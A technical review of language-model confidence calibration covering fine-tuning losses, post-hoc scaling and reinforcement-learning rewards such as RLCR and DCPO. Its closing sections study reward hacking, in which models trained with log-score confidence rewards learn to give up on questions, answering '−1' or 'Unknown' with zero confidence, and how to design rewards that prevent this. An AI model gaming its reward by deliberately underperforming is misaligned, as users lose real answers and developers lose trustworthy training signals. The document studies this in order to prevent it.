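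Ma and colleagues had less success with a neural network that took the log probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens as input. On five maths benchmarks its AUROC was 0.575, compared with 0.749 for the model's own sequence probability. They conclude that reinforcement learning had distorted the model's internal representations too much to correct later, but their network never received those representations. It was also trained to predict average accuracy on each question, which is the same for right and wrong attempts.

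### Another round of supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes more work because it changes the model itself, so the developer has to check that its other abilities haven't got worse. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO on the same 35,000 examples, drawn from the training sets of seven benchmarks. All three runs lasted 1,600 steps and started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose developers had finished its training with GRPO.

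For questions with fixed options, Xie and colleagues measured confidence by the probabilities of the labels. For maths and trivia, they used a version of P(True) with "Yes" and "No" as the possible replies.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
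| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

These averages agree with the results for the individual benchmarks. But the abstract is only partly right that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. Both lowered ECE relative to the released model, mainly by raising accuracy, and only DPO lowered AUROC. The supervised run also didn't start from the paper's own GRPO run, so any damage it repaired came from the Qwen developers' training. We can't tell how much damage there was without results for the base model.

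The effect of the objective is clearest in the trivia results. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. After GRPO, average confidence was about 0.01 or less in every group with accuracy of 44% or lower, and 0.96 or more in every group with accuracy of 67% or higher. The correctness reward acts as a linear score on "Yes" and "No", so it favours certainty in whichever is more likely. After supervised fine-tuning, confidence rose gradually from 0.12 to 0.94 as accuracy rose from 5% to 98%.

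In the released model, one group had an average confidence of 0.98 but an accuracy of 34%. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it never moves a yes-or-no probability across 0.5. Platt scaling might, since it adds a constant to the logit as well as rescaling it.

Xie and colleagues used an answer key to produce the labels they call self-distilled. For maths, they sampled solutions from the model and kept the first with the right answer. For trivia, they sampled until an answer matched a reference. Training on the model's own solutions preserved its style of reasoning and raised maths accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the benchmark's solutions lowered it to 83.1%. To teach the model to judge its answers, they mixed right and wrong attempts. The supervised run therefore trained the model directly in self-assessment, under the log score, on the same kinds of question as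 the test.

The fine-tuned model was also better at deciding when to search for documents to answer a trivia question. Searching whenever its confidence fell below 0.7 gave 95% of the accuracy gain from always searching, with 58% of the searches. The released model searched on 25% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and only 31% at 0.9, because so few of its confidences fell between those thresholds.

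### Training the answer and the confidence separately

A developer who is still running reinforcement learning can train confidence alongside the answers. In DCPO, a method from Ma and colleagues, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1. The answer tokens receive only the usual correctness reward, and the confidence tokens receive only −|c − t|. Here c is the stated confidence, and t is halfway between the result of this attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers among eight attempts. If six of the eight are right, t is 0.875 for a right attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one.

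Ma and colleagues argue for this separation with a theorem. They claim that if a model is overconfident on average but more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, the gradient that raises accuracy conflicts with the gradient that reduces calibration error. They measure calibration error by comparing average confidence with accuracy, but in their proof they hold accuracy fixed when they differentiate that error.

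Suppose accuracy is 0.60 and average confidence is 0.90, with 0.95 on right answers and 0.825 on wrong ones. If an update raises accuracy to 0.61 without changing those two confidence levels, average confidence rises to about 0.901. That rise counts as a loss of calibration in the proof, but the gap between confidence and accuracy has narrowed from 0.30 to 0.291. Average confidence rises by the increase in accuracy times the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. That difference can't exceed 1, so the gap never widens, and the theorem doesn't establish a conflict.

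A combined reward could still interfere with learning to reason, because the reward for a correct solution would depend partly on the confidence stated after it. The experiments support separation better than the theorem does. The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, using stated confidence. RLCR adds a Brier score for the stated confidence to the correctness reward.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
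|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate signals | 57.3% | 0.258 |

GRPO's accuracy was 60.4% when the model didn't have to state a confidence, so DCPO kept the full gain from reinforcement learning. RLCR was almost as well calibrated but less accurate.

The confidence reward is flawed because it uses absolute error, which isn't a proper score. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. In a large group, t is 0.85 for right attempts and 0.35 for wrong ones. Reporting the median of t minimizes the expected error, so the model does best by reporting 0.85 rather than the honest 0.70. Ma and colleagues' proof that the method leads to honest confidence assumes a strictly proper score, so it doesn't apply to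 the reward they used. Setting t to the group's accuracy alone would remove this incentive to exaggerate, but in their tests it raised ECE to 0.209. Training lasted only about 120 steps, so the models may have stopped well short of either optimum.

### Whether the information survived

Successful repair suggests that the model kept information about uncertainty through post-training, but the model could also have learned it from the new labels. Xie and colleagues' supervised run can't separate these explanations. AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, so the fine-tuned model ranked its answers better than before, and it may have learned to do so from the labels. The AUROC of 0.806 before the repair is better evidence that the information survived, because the released model's outputs already separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Researchers could measure what the labels added by fine-tuning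 on some subjects and testing on others.

Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it can't add information about which questions are hard. If the rescaled confidences are calibrated and also distinguish easy questions from hard ones, that information must have been in the original probabilities. A low ECE alone doesn't show this, since a model can achieve it by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy.

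Tan and colleagues' linear map is more direct evidence, because it recovers much of the base model's calibration without any correctness labels. Its ECE was no worse on average on datasets it hadn't trained on. They conclude that the information remains in the post-trained model's activations. But the map has millions of parameters, and the activations also encode the question and answer. The map could therefore have learned which kinds of question make the base model uncertain, even if the post-trained model retained no uncertainty of its own.

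Zollo and colleagues' results make that a serious possibility. Their agreement probe worked almost as well with activations from Gemma 3 4B, which had only read the question and the other model's answer. Training Tan and colleagues' map on an unrelated model's activations would test whether the post-trained model's own activations contain anything more.

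## Choosing a loss for supervised fine-tuning

Developers who do their own fine-tuning can choose a loss that leaves less miscalibration to correct afterwards. They usually use the log loss, as in pretraining. Several recent papers report higher accuracy with other losses, but some of those losses reward overconfidence.

### What the log loss preserves

Fine-tuning with the log loss rewards a model for matching how often each reply occurs in the demonstrations. Xie and colleagues point out that this produces calibrated confidence if the training data are representative of the task. But the demonstrations reflect what their writers knew, which may include things the model has not learned.

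Suppose the demonstrations include 100 questions about people's birthdays. The writers knew 90 of the dates and wrote "I don't know" for the other ten. The model knows only 50 of the dates, all of which the writers also knew, and can't tell which of the remaining 50 they knew. The writers gave a date for 40 of those 50, so the model's best prediction is a date with probability 80% and "I don't know" with probability 20%. It will therefore guess on four out of five of the questions it can't answer. Although its probabilities are calibrated, a reader sees only the date it writes.

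Switching to another strictly proper loss wouldn't help, because all strictly proper losses have the same optimum. The developer has to change the demonstrations, for example by making "I don't know" the target reply for questions where the model's own sampled answers are mostly wrong.

Fine-tuning datasets are also small, and developers often train on them for several epochs, or passes through the data. Most prompts have only one reply, so the loss keeps falling as the model grows more certain of that reply, even if others would be just as good. Measurements of the effect are mixed. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared the first and last epochs for 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure. Confidence became a worse guide to answer quality in 110 of them, but only two of these declines were statistically significant. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration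 Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than their base models in every language tested. But developers often add preference training to such models, so the log loss may not be the cause.

### Losses that use only the observed token

A language model's vocabulary has more than two tokens, so the uniqueness theorem applies to its training loss. If the loss depends only on the observed token's probability q, it must have the form B − A ln q, with A positive, for the data's distribution to be its unique optimum.

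One family of alternatives uses the score qᵃ/a, where a is between 0 and 1. As a approaches 0, the score behaves like the log score, apart from a constant, and at a = 1 it is the linear score. If the true frequencies are p, moving a little probability from token j to token i changes the expected score in proportion to pᵢqᵢᵃ⁻¹ − pⱼqⱼᵃ⁻¹. At the optimum this is zero for every pair, which gives

qᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1−a)).

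Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the optimum is the true distribution at temperature 1 − a. The table shows the result for true probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| a | Implied temperature | Optimal probabilities of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (log score) | 1 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.625, 0.289, 0.085 |
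| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.783, 0.196, 0.022 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 |
| 1 (linear score) | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

At a temperature of 1, a perfectly trained model with a = 0.5 samples from the same distribution as a perfectly trained log-loss model at a temperature of 0.5. A developer who uses the log loss can therefore get the sharper text by lowering the temperature, and still has the original probabilities. Raising the temperature to 2 recovers these probabilities from the a = 0.5 model, but they can't be recovered from a model trained with a = 1.

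*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested this family with values of a up to 10. When a is above 1, the best report is still certainty in the most common token, but training may make the model certain of a less common one. Suppose one token follows a context 60% of the time and another 40%, and the model starts by giving the first a probability of 0.45 and the second 0.55. With a = 10, training pushes the model towards the second token, because the updates depend much more on which token already has the higher probability than on how often each occurs.

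They also tried a log loss that skips any token with a probability below 0.2. If the model starts at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), C's probability doesn't rise when C occurs but falls whenever A or B occurs, so the model ends up at (⅔, ⅓, 0). Focal loss, which comes from image recognition, has the opposite effect and makes the forecast underconfident. It multiplies the log loss by a power of 1 − q to give more weight to tokens with low probability. With a power of 1, the optimum is about (0.53, 0.34, 0.13).

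Some ways of reweighting the log loss don't change its optimum. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weights based on the observed token's probability from weights based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its prediction. An entropy weight is the same whichever token occurs, so if training treats it as a constant when computing the gradient, the average correction is still zero only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies.

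### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

The best-known of these alternatives is Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose in *On the Generalization of SFT*. DFT multiplies each token's log loss by the token's probability q, and treats that multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. Since q times the gradient of ln q equals the gradient of q, each update is the same as under the linear score. DFT therefore creates the same incentive as a correctness reward, which is to become certain of the most common continuation.

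Wu and colleagues derive DFT by rewriting ordinary fine-tuning as reinforcement learning. In that form, a demonstration earns a reward of 1/q, where q is the model's probability for the observed token, so the reward grows without limit as q approaches zero. They blame this for unstable training and poor generalisation, and multiply the gradient by q to cancel it. But the 1/q multiplies a gradient that also approaches zero as q does. For the observed token's logit, the product is 1 − q, which never exceeds 1. The factor of 1/q also makes the log score proper.

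*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes a loss by the target distribution its updates imply. Under the log loss, the target for the observed token is always 100%. With a DFT-style weight, the target is 2q − q², where q is the model's probability for that token, so a token at 1% has a target of about 2%. DFT therefore leaves the model's prediction mostly unchanged when the observed token had a low probability.

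This helps on some tasks and badly hurts performance on others. Li, Qiu and colleagues compared their linear objective, which they call essentially equivalent to DFT, with the log loss on tasks where the models had different levels of prior ability. They measured prior ability by the average probability a model gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning.

| Task and model | Average probability before fine-tuning | Accuracy with log loss | Accuracy with linear score |
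|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Maths, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Novel text puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0% |

They suggest that improbable tokens are mostly noise when a model already predicts the demonstrations well, but are what it needs to learn when it predicts them badly. Wu and colleagues found the same weakness on Natural Questions, where the log loss raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

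Neither paper's main results include a calibration measure, but other evidence suggests that DFT sharpens the distribution, as the theory predicts. Wu and colleagues plotted the probabilities of the training tokens and found that DFT moved more of them to very high or very low values. Many of the tokens with the lowest probabilities were punctuation or words such as "the" and "let". They also measured accuracy by sampling at a temperature of 1, which favours a sharpened model over one that needs a lower temperature.

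Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a more informative comparison in *Beyond Distribution Matching*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on general chat data with several losses, keeping the other settings the same. The table shows the share of competition maths (MATH-500) and programming (HumanEval+) problems each resulting model solved in one attempt and in at least one of four, at sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8.

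| Loss | Maths, one attempt | Maths, four attempts | Code, one attempt | Code, four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 48.1% | 71.2% | 45.5% | 71.6% |
| Log loss | 28.0% | 54.9% | 44.2% | 69.6% |
| DFT | 47.7% | 59.6% | 64.1% | 70.0% |
| LP-SFT | 49.6% | 77.5% | 57.9% | 81.7% |
| SRP-SFT | 54.6% | 80.5% | 62.8% | 83.9% |

With a single attempt, DFT leads the log loss by 20 points on both maths and code. With four attempts, its lead shrinks to 5 points on maths and almost disappears on code. Sharpening would have this effect, because a sharpened model gives its most probable answer more often on the first attempt and then tends to repeat it.

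LP-SFT and SRP-SFT both keep the log loss and add a term that protects what the base model learned about other plausible tokens. LP-SFT penalises any change in the relative probabilities of the ten likeliest alternatives. SRP-SFT, which Wang and colleagues introduce, applies a penalty only when the gap between two alternatives narrows. If the base model's predictions already match the demonstrations, neither term moves the optimum, whereas DFT's optimum puts all the probability on one token. LP-SFT beat DFT on maths by 2 points with one attempt and by 18 with four, so at least some of DFT's gain in accuracy doesn't require an improper loss. The table covers only one model and one training run per loss, and DFT did better on code with one attempt.

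Another way to limit DFT is to penalize the model for moving away from the base model. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that DFT drifted far from the base model when they trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. DFT lowered average accuracy from 31.4% to 29.2%, while the log loss raised it to 33.4%. Adding a penalty to DFT of 0.05 times the KL divergence from the base model's distribution to the fine-tuned model's raised accuracy to 42.0%. The penalty amounts to a weak log score on the tokens the base model would predict. It rules out complete certainty but leaves the model far from calibrated. If the base model and the demonstrations both have probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a linear score with this penalty has its optimum at about (0.946, 0.045, 0.009).

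### Brier and spherical losses

A developer who wants improbable tokens to have less influence can also use the Brier score. Like DFT's gradient, its gradient nearly vanishes when the model gave the observed token a tiny probability, but its optimum is the honest forecast.

Shao and colleagues believe they were the first to train text generators on proper scores other than the log score. The log score did best when they trained models from scratch. They then tried starting with the log score and switching to another score for the last part of training. On English-to-German translation, this raised a small model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 27.6 to 28.0 with the Brier score and 28.1 with the spherical score.

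Fine-tuning LLaMA models on 52,000 instruction-following demonstrations produced larger gains. LLaMA-7B's average score over four translation directions was 17.6 with the log loss, 20.9 with the Brier loss and 21.0 with the spherical loss. For LLaMA-13B, the averages were 20.7, 22.4 and 22.1. On open-ended questions, the Brier and spherical models were better at reasoning and extracting information, while the log-loss model was better at writing, role-play and science.

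Shao and colleagues also tracked all three scores on unseen translations while they fine-tuned the small model. Training with the Brier or spherical loss improved the Brier score, the spherical score and BLEU, but the log score fell sharply. The model must have been giving much lower probabilities to some of the words the human translators used. BLEU wouldn't reflect this, because the researchers generated translations with beam search, which looks for a highly probable sentence and so depends mainly on the most likely tokens.

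They didn't measure calibration, so it is unclear whether the models' confidence became less accurate. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did measure it in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, but they trained models to forecast real events, using five proper scores as rewards. The log-trained model had the lowest calibration error, and the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and AUROC. We can only guess whether these results carry over to learning from demonstrations. Anyone who fine-tunes with a Brier loss should check both ECE and the log score on unseen text.

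### Label smoothing

Label smoothing keeps the log loss but changes the target. Instead of treating the observed token as 100% certain, the developer gives it 1 − ε and spreads the remaining ε evenly over all m possible tokens. The optimum becomes

(1 − ε)pᵢ + ε/m.

With three outcomes and ε = 0.1, true probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) become about (0.573, 0.303, 0.123). The result is underconfident by design, but someone who knows ε can undo the change by subtracting ε/m and dividing by 1 − ε.

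Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three models on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing at ε = 0.1. Smoothing lowered ECE in all 27 comparisons, although two rows for different models have identical figures on one benchmark, which is probably a copying error. These are the MMLU results after training on the Tulu 3 dataset.

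| Model | Accuracy without → with smoothing | ECE without → with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% → 60.3% | 0.096 → 0.028 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 65.1% → 64.6% | 0.050 → 0.012 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.3% → 53.1% | 0.341 → 0.020 |

The change in the target may not explain these improvements. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so smoothing adds only about 4 in 10 million to the probability of each answer letter. If an evaluator rescales the four letters' probabilities to add up to one, as is common, the smoothed optimum gives almost the same confidence as the original. A more likely cause is smoothing's effect on training. Huang, Lu and Zeng show that it acts roughly like a penalty on the gaps between the largest logit and the others, which could make the model's predictions less extreme in general.

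Label smoothing helped LLaMA 3 8B more than the 1B and 3B versions. Huang, Lu and Zeng argue that a small network with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probabilities enough to be overconfident, and smoothing can only lower confidence. But smoothing also helped Gemma 2 2B, which is small. They attribute this to the cap on its logits, but a cap limits how confident a model can be, so by their own theorem it should make overconfidence harder.

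Smoothing also makes the text a model generates worse. A model that fitted the smoothed target perfectly would pick a completely random token one time in ten, and only 12% of 20-token replies would contain no such tokens. Developers therefore need to exclude very improbable tokens when sampling.

Shao and colleagues extend smoothing to other scores by replacing S(q, i) with

(1 − ε)S(q, i) + (ε/m) Σⱼ S(q, j).

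The expected value is the same as that of S when outcomes follow the smoothed distribution, so that distribution is the optimum for any strictly proper S. Smoothing doesn't fix the linear score. The probabilities add up to one, so its extra term is always ε/m and the optimum still puts all the probability on one outcome.

In practice the Brier and spherical scores barely penalise a model for ignoring outcomes with tiny probabilities, so they do little to encourage smoothing. Shao and colleagues fix this by adding a log penalty for every token whose probability is below ε/m. The smoothed target gives every token at least that probability, so the penalty is zero there and the optimum doesn't move. They tested this on translation from ten languages into English, starting from a model trained with label smoothing that had an average BLEU of 33.9. Fine-tuning with the plain Brier score lowered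 the average to 33.6. The smoothed Brier score gave 33.8, and adding the log penalty raised that to 34.5.

### A Brier loss for written confidence

All of these losses apply to the text of the demonstrations. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, instead train the percentage that a model writes after its answer. They take the probabilities q₀, …, q₁₀₀ that the model gives to the numbers from 0 to 100, rescaled to add up to one, and minimise

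Σᵢ qᵢ(y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is the squared error of the written number, averaged over the numbers the model might write. If the answer has a chance r of being right, the expected loss is

r(1 − r) + Σᵢ qᵢ(i/100 − r)².

The model does best by putting all its probability on the number closest to r. If r = 0.70, it should always write "70%", so its confidence is the number it writes, not the probability of the tokens that express it.

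Ordinary fine-tuning on confidence labels would give a different result. Suppose the training examples put "100%" after every right answer and "0%" after every wrong one. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the best model under the log loss writes "100%" with probability 0.70 and "0%" with probability 0.30. Those token probabilities are calibrated, but a reader of any single reply sees complete certainty. Scoring the average of the possible numbers wouldn't solve this, because a model that wrote "50%" half the time and "90%" otherwise would still have the ideal average of 70%. ConfTuner's loss adds a penalty of 0.04 for that spread.

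Li, Wu and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, and tested them on HotpotQA and four other datasets. The table gives ECE before and after training.

| Model | HotpotQA | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 |

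The improvement only partly carries over to new datasets. On grade-school maths, for instance, Qwen's ECE fell only from 0.131 to 0.130. The method needs an answer key but not target confidences, because the model can learn r from many right and wrong answers.

Supervised training on stated confidence can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a stage of this training, CalibSFT, before RLCR, which rewards correct answers and accurate confidence. CalibSFT lowered ECE from 0.231 to 0.120 on the MinervaMath benchmark and from 0.524 to 0.309 on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. On the easier MATH-500 problems, where RLCR alone had left the model underconfident, it raised the model's confidence and lowered ECE from 0.075 to 0.039.

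## Rewarding a stated confidence together with a correct answer

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for being honest about its uncertainty as well as for being right. The model writes an answer and then a probability that the answer is right, and the reward depends on that probability and on whether the answer is right.

The stated probability is a forecast with only two outcomes, right and wrong, so locality gives no reason to prefer the log score. If the answer were fixed, the model would maximize its expected score under any strictly proper rule by stating its actual probability of being right. But the model writes its own answer, so it also chooses the event it is forecasting, and some strictly proper rules then reward it for answering badly.

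### How a wrong answer can pay

Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't control the weather, a model chooses the answer whose correctness it forecasts. With a proper score alone, it can always earn the highest possible reward by writing an answer that is sure to be wrong and giving it a confidence of 0%. The developer therefore also has to reward correct answers.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer plus the log score of the stated confidence c. A right answer then earns 1 + ln c and a wrong one earns ln(1 − c). A model that has a chance p of being right and reports it honestly expects

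p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19. A nonsense answer with a confidence near zero earns about 0, so the model does better by giving up. An honest attempt breaks even only when its chance of being right reaches about 65%.

With the two-outcome Brier score in place of the log score, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The honest model now expects

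p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p − p(1 − p) = p².

This is never negative and rises with p, so trying is always worthwhile. But if the Brier score counts double, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%.

| Chance of being right | Correctness + log score | Correctness + Brier score | Correctness + 2 × Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
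| 25% | −0.31 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| 50% | −0.19 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The safe rewards are those that never give a right answer less than a wrong answer stated with the same confidence. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If a model's chance of being right rises from p to p + ε, its expected reward rises by about ε[f(p) − g(p)]. Updating the stated confidence to match adds almost nothing, because p was already the best report. More effort is therefore always rewarded if f(c) is never less than g(c).

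The log reward fails this test at low confidence. At c = 0.1, a right answer gets −1.30 and a wrong one gets −0.11. The two rewards are equal at a confidence of about 27%, and below that level a model loses reward by becoming more accurate. Raising the correctness term from 1 to 5 lowers the break-even point, where expected reward is zero, from 65% to about 2%. No finite correctness term removes the problem, because ln c has no lower limit.

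Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that adding a large enough reward for correctness to any bounded proper score makes both honesty and best effort optimal. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), who are not the BaseCal group, call such a reward non-hackable. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, they extended the result to correctness rewards that vary with the stated confidence. Let f be the total reward for a correct answer and g the total reward for a wrong one. Under a proper reward, f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, so the reward is non-hackable if f is at least as large as g when confidence is close to zero.

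The score therefore doesn't have to be bounded at both ends. One reward that Tan and colleagues take from earlier work gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with complete certainty gets an infinite penalty, as under the log score, but a model still always does better by trying to answer correctly. The trap comes from the log score's unlimited penalty for a right answer given with no confidence, not from its unlimited penalty for confident mistakes.

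### RLCR

Damani and colleagues propose the reward with a single Brier score and call it RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence. They used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, a step that can push forecasts towards certainty.

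The main training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs of source text. Answering normally requires combining two of the paragraphs. The researchers removed one of these from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the training set would include questions the model could only guess at. They tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

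Most of the alternatives in the table start from a model trained with a correctness reward alone and get a confidence some other way. The two classifiers are separate 7-billion-parameter models that read the question and the first model's solution and predict whether the solution is right. One was trained with the log loss and the other with the Brier loss. The last three columns give averages over the other datasets.

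| Source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Same, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
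| Same, log-loss classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Same, Brier-loss classifier | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than a point. The model trained only for correctness almost always stated a confidence of 90% or more, so a reader couldn't use its stated confidence to decide which answers to trust. Its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, but they were far too high. Temperature scaling might have corrected much of that error with little computation, but Damani and colleagues didn't include it in the comparison.

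The improvement was smaller on the other datasets. The average ECE of 0.21 is less than half the correctness-trained model's, but it still means that confidence typically differs from accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Results for a single dataset can also mislead. The correctness-trained model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it states 85% to 100% confidence on everything, and all the methods got about 90% of that dataset right.

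RLCR had less of an advantage over the classifiers in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, it reduced ECE on maths benchmarks from 0.26 to 0.10, and both classifiers also reached 0.10. The classifiers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR caught up when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples containing analyses written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but accuracy on other subjects then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a prompt instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

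The classifiers also allow a direct comparison of the log and Brier losses on a two-outcome forecast, and neither is consistently better. On unfamiliar datasets, the log-loss classifier had the lower ECE after training on HotpotQA (0.24 against 0.33), but the Brier-loss classifier did after training on mathematics (0.27 against 0.33).

Part of RLCR's gain could come from the written analysis rather than the reward. To check, Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model to write a similar analysis. This lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09 and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and a developer who wants short responses can skip the analysis and keep most of the benefit.

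### Models that give up

Damani and colleagues also tested the log version of their reward. They built an artificial task in which a model sees up to five random draws from five options and predicts the next one. The prompt allowed it to answer "−1" with a confidence of 0 if it was unsure. Under the log reward, the model learned to give that answer almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero. Under the Brier reward, it got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02. But on HotpotQA, the log reward gave an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07, both only slightly worse than with the Brier reward.

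Tan and colleagues showed that the collapse can happen on ordinary questions too. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 13 different rewards on two maths datasets and two versions of HotpotQA, one with two source paragraphs removed at random. The table gives accuracy for some of these rewards. The "easy" and "hard" labels are the researchers' own.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA with removals, easy | HotpotQA with removals, hard | Full HotpotQA |
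|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Log score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness + log | 27.5% | 0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 31.9% | 0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 65.4% |
| Correctness + Brier | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |

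Without a reward for correctness, accuracy fell to almost zero in every case. With one, the two hackable rewards still eliminated accuracy on DeepMath, but on the reduced HotpotQA they lowered it unevenly. There, the model trained with the double Brier reward kept 84% of the original accuracy on easy questions but only 46% on hard ones, as one would expect if it gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. This difference is easy to miss in an overall average. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

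The theory predicts when giving up earns more reward than trying, but not whether a model will learn to give up during training. On the hard BigMath problems, a model trained only for correctness is right 32% of the time, far below the log reward's break-even point of 65%, yet accuracy under that reward fell only to 27.5%. BigMath also contains many problems that the model nearly always solves. The model would have lost reward if a habit of giving up had spread to those, which may have kept it from giving up on the harder ones. Tan and colleagues leave the question open.

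The log score became safe once they reduced its weight to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. The lowest confidence the model could report was 1/202, and at that level a right answer earns 1 − (ln 202)/(ln 202) = 0, while a wrong one earns slightly less than 0. If a developer treats every confidence below a floor ε as ε, the log score is safe at any weight up to 1/ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 0.22 for a floor of 1%. The floor doesn't give the model a reason to misreport, as a minimum probability does for students in a multiple-choice exam, because there is no third outcome to which the model could shift probability. With a 1% floor, a model with a 0.5% chance of being right earns the same whether it reports 0%, 0.5% or 1%.

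A safe reward can still weaken the incentive to be accurate. Under the Brier version, raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 when correctness alone is rewarded. The reward that gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one adds only about 0.004. Accuracy on the hard DeepMath problems was 29.2% with that reward and 41.9% with correctness alone, and the weak incentive may be one reason. If accuracy stops improving on hard problems, a developer can halve the weight of the Brier score, which changes the expected reward from p² to (p + p²)/2 without changing the best confidence to report.

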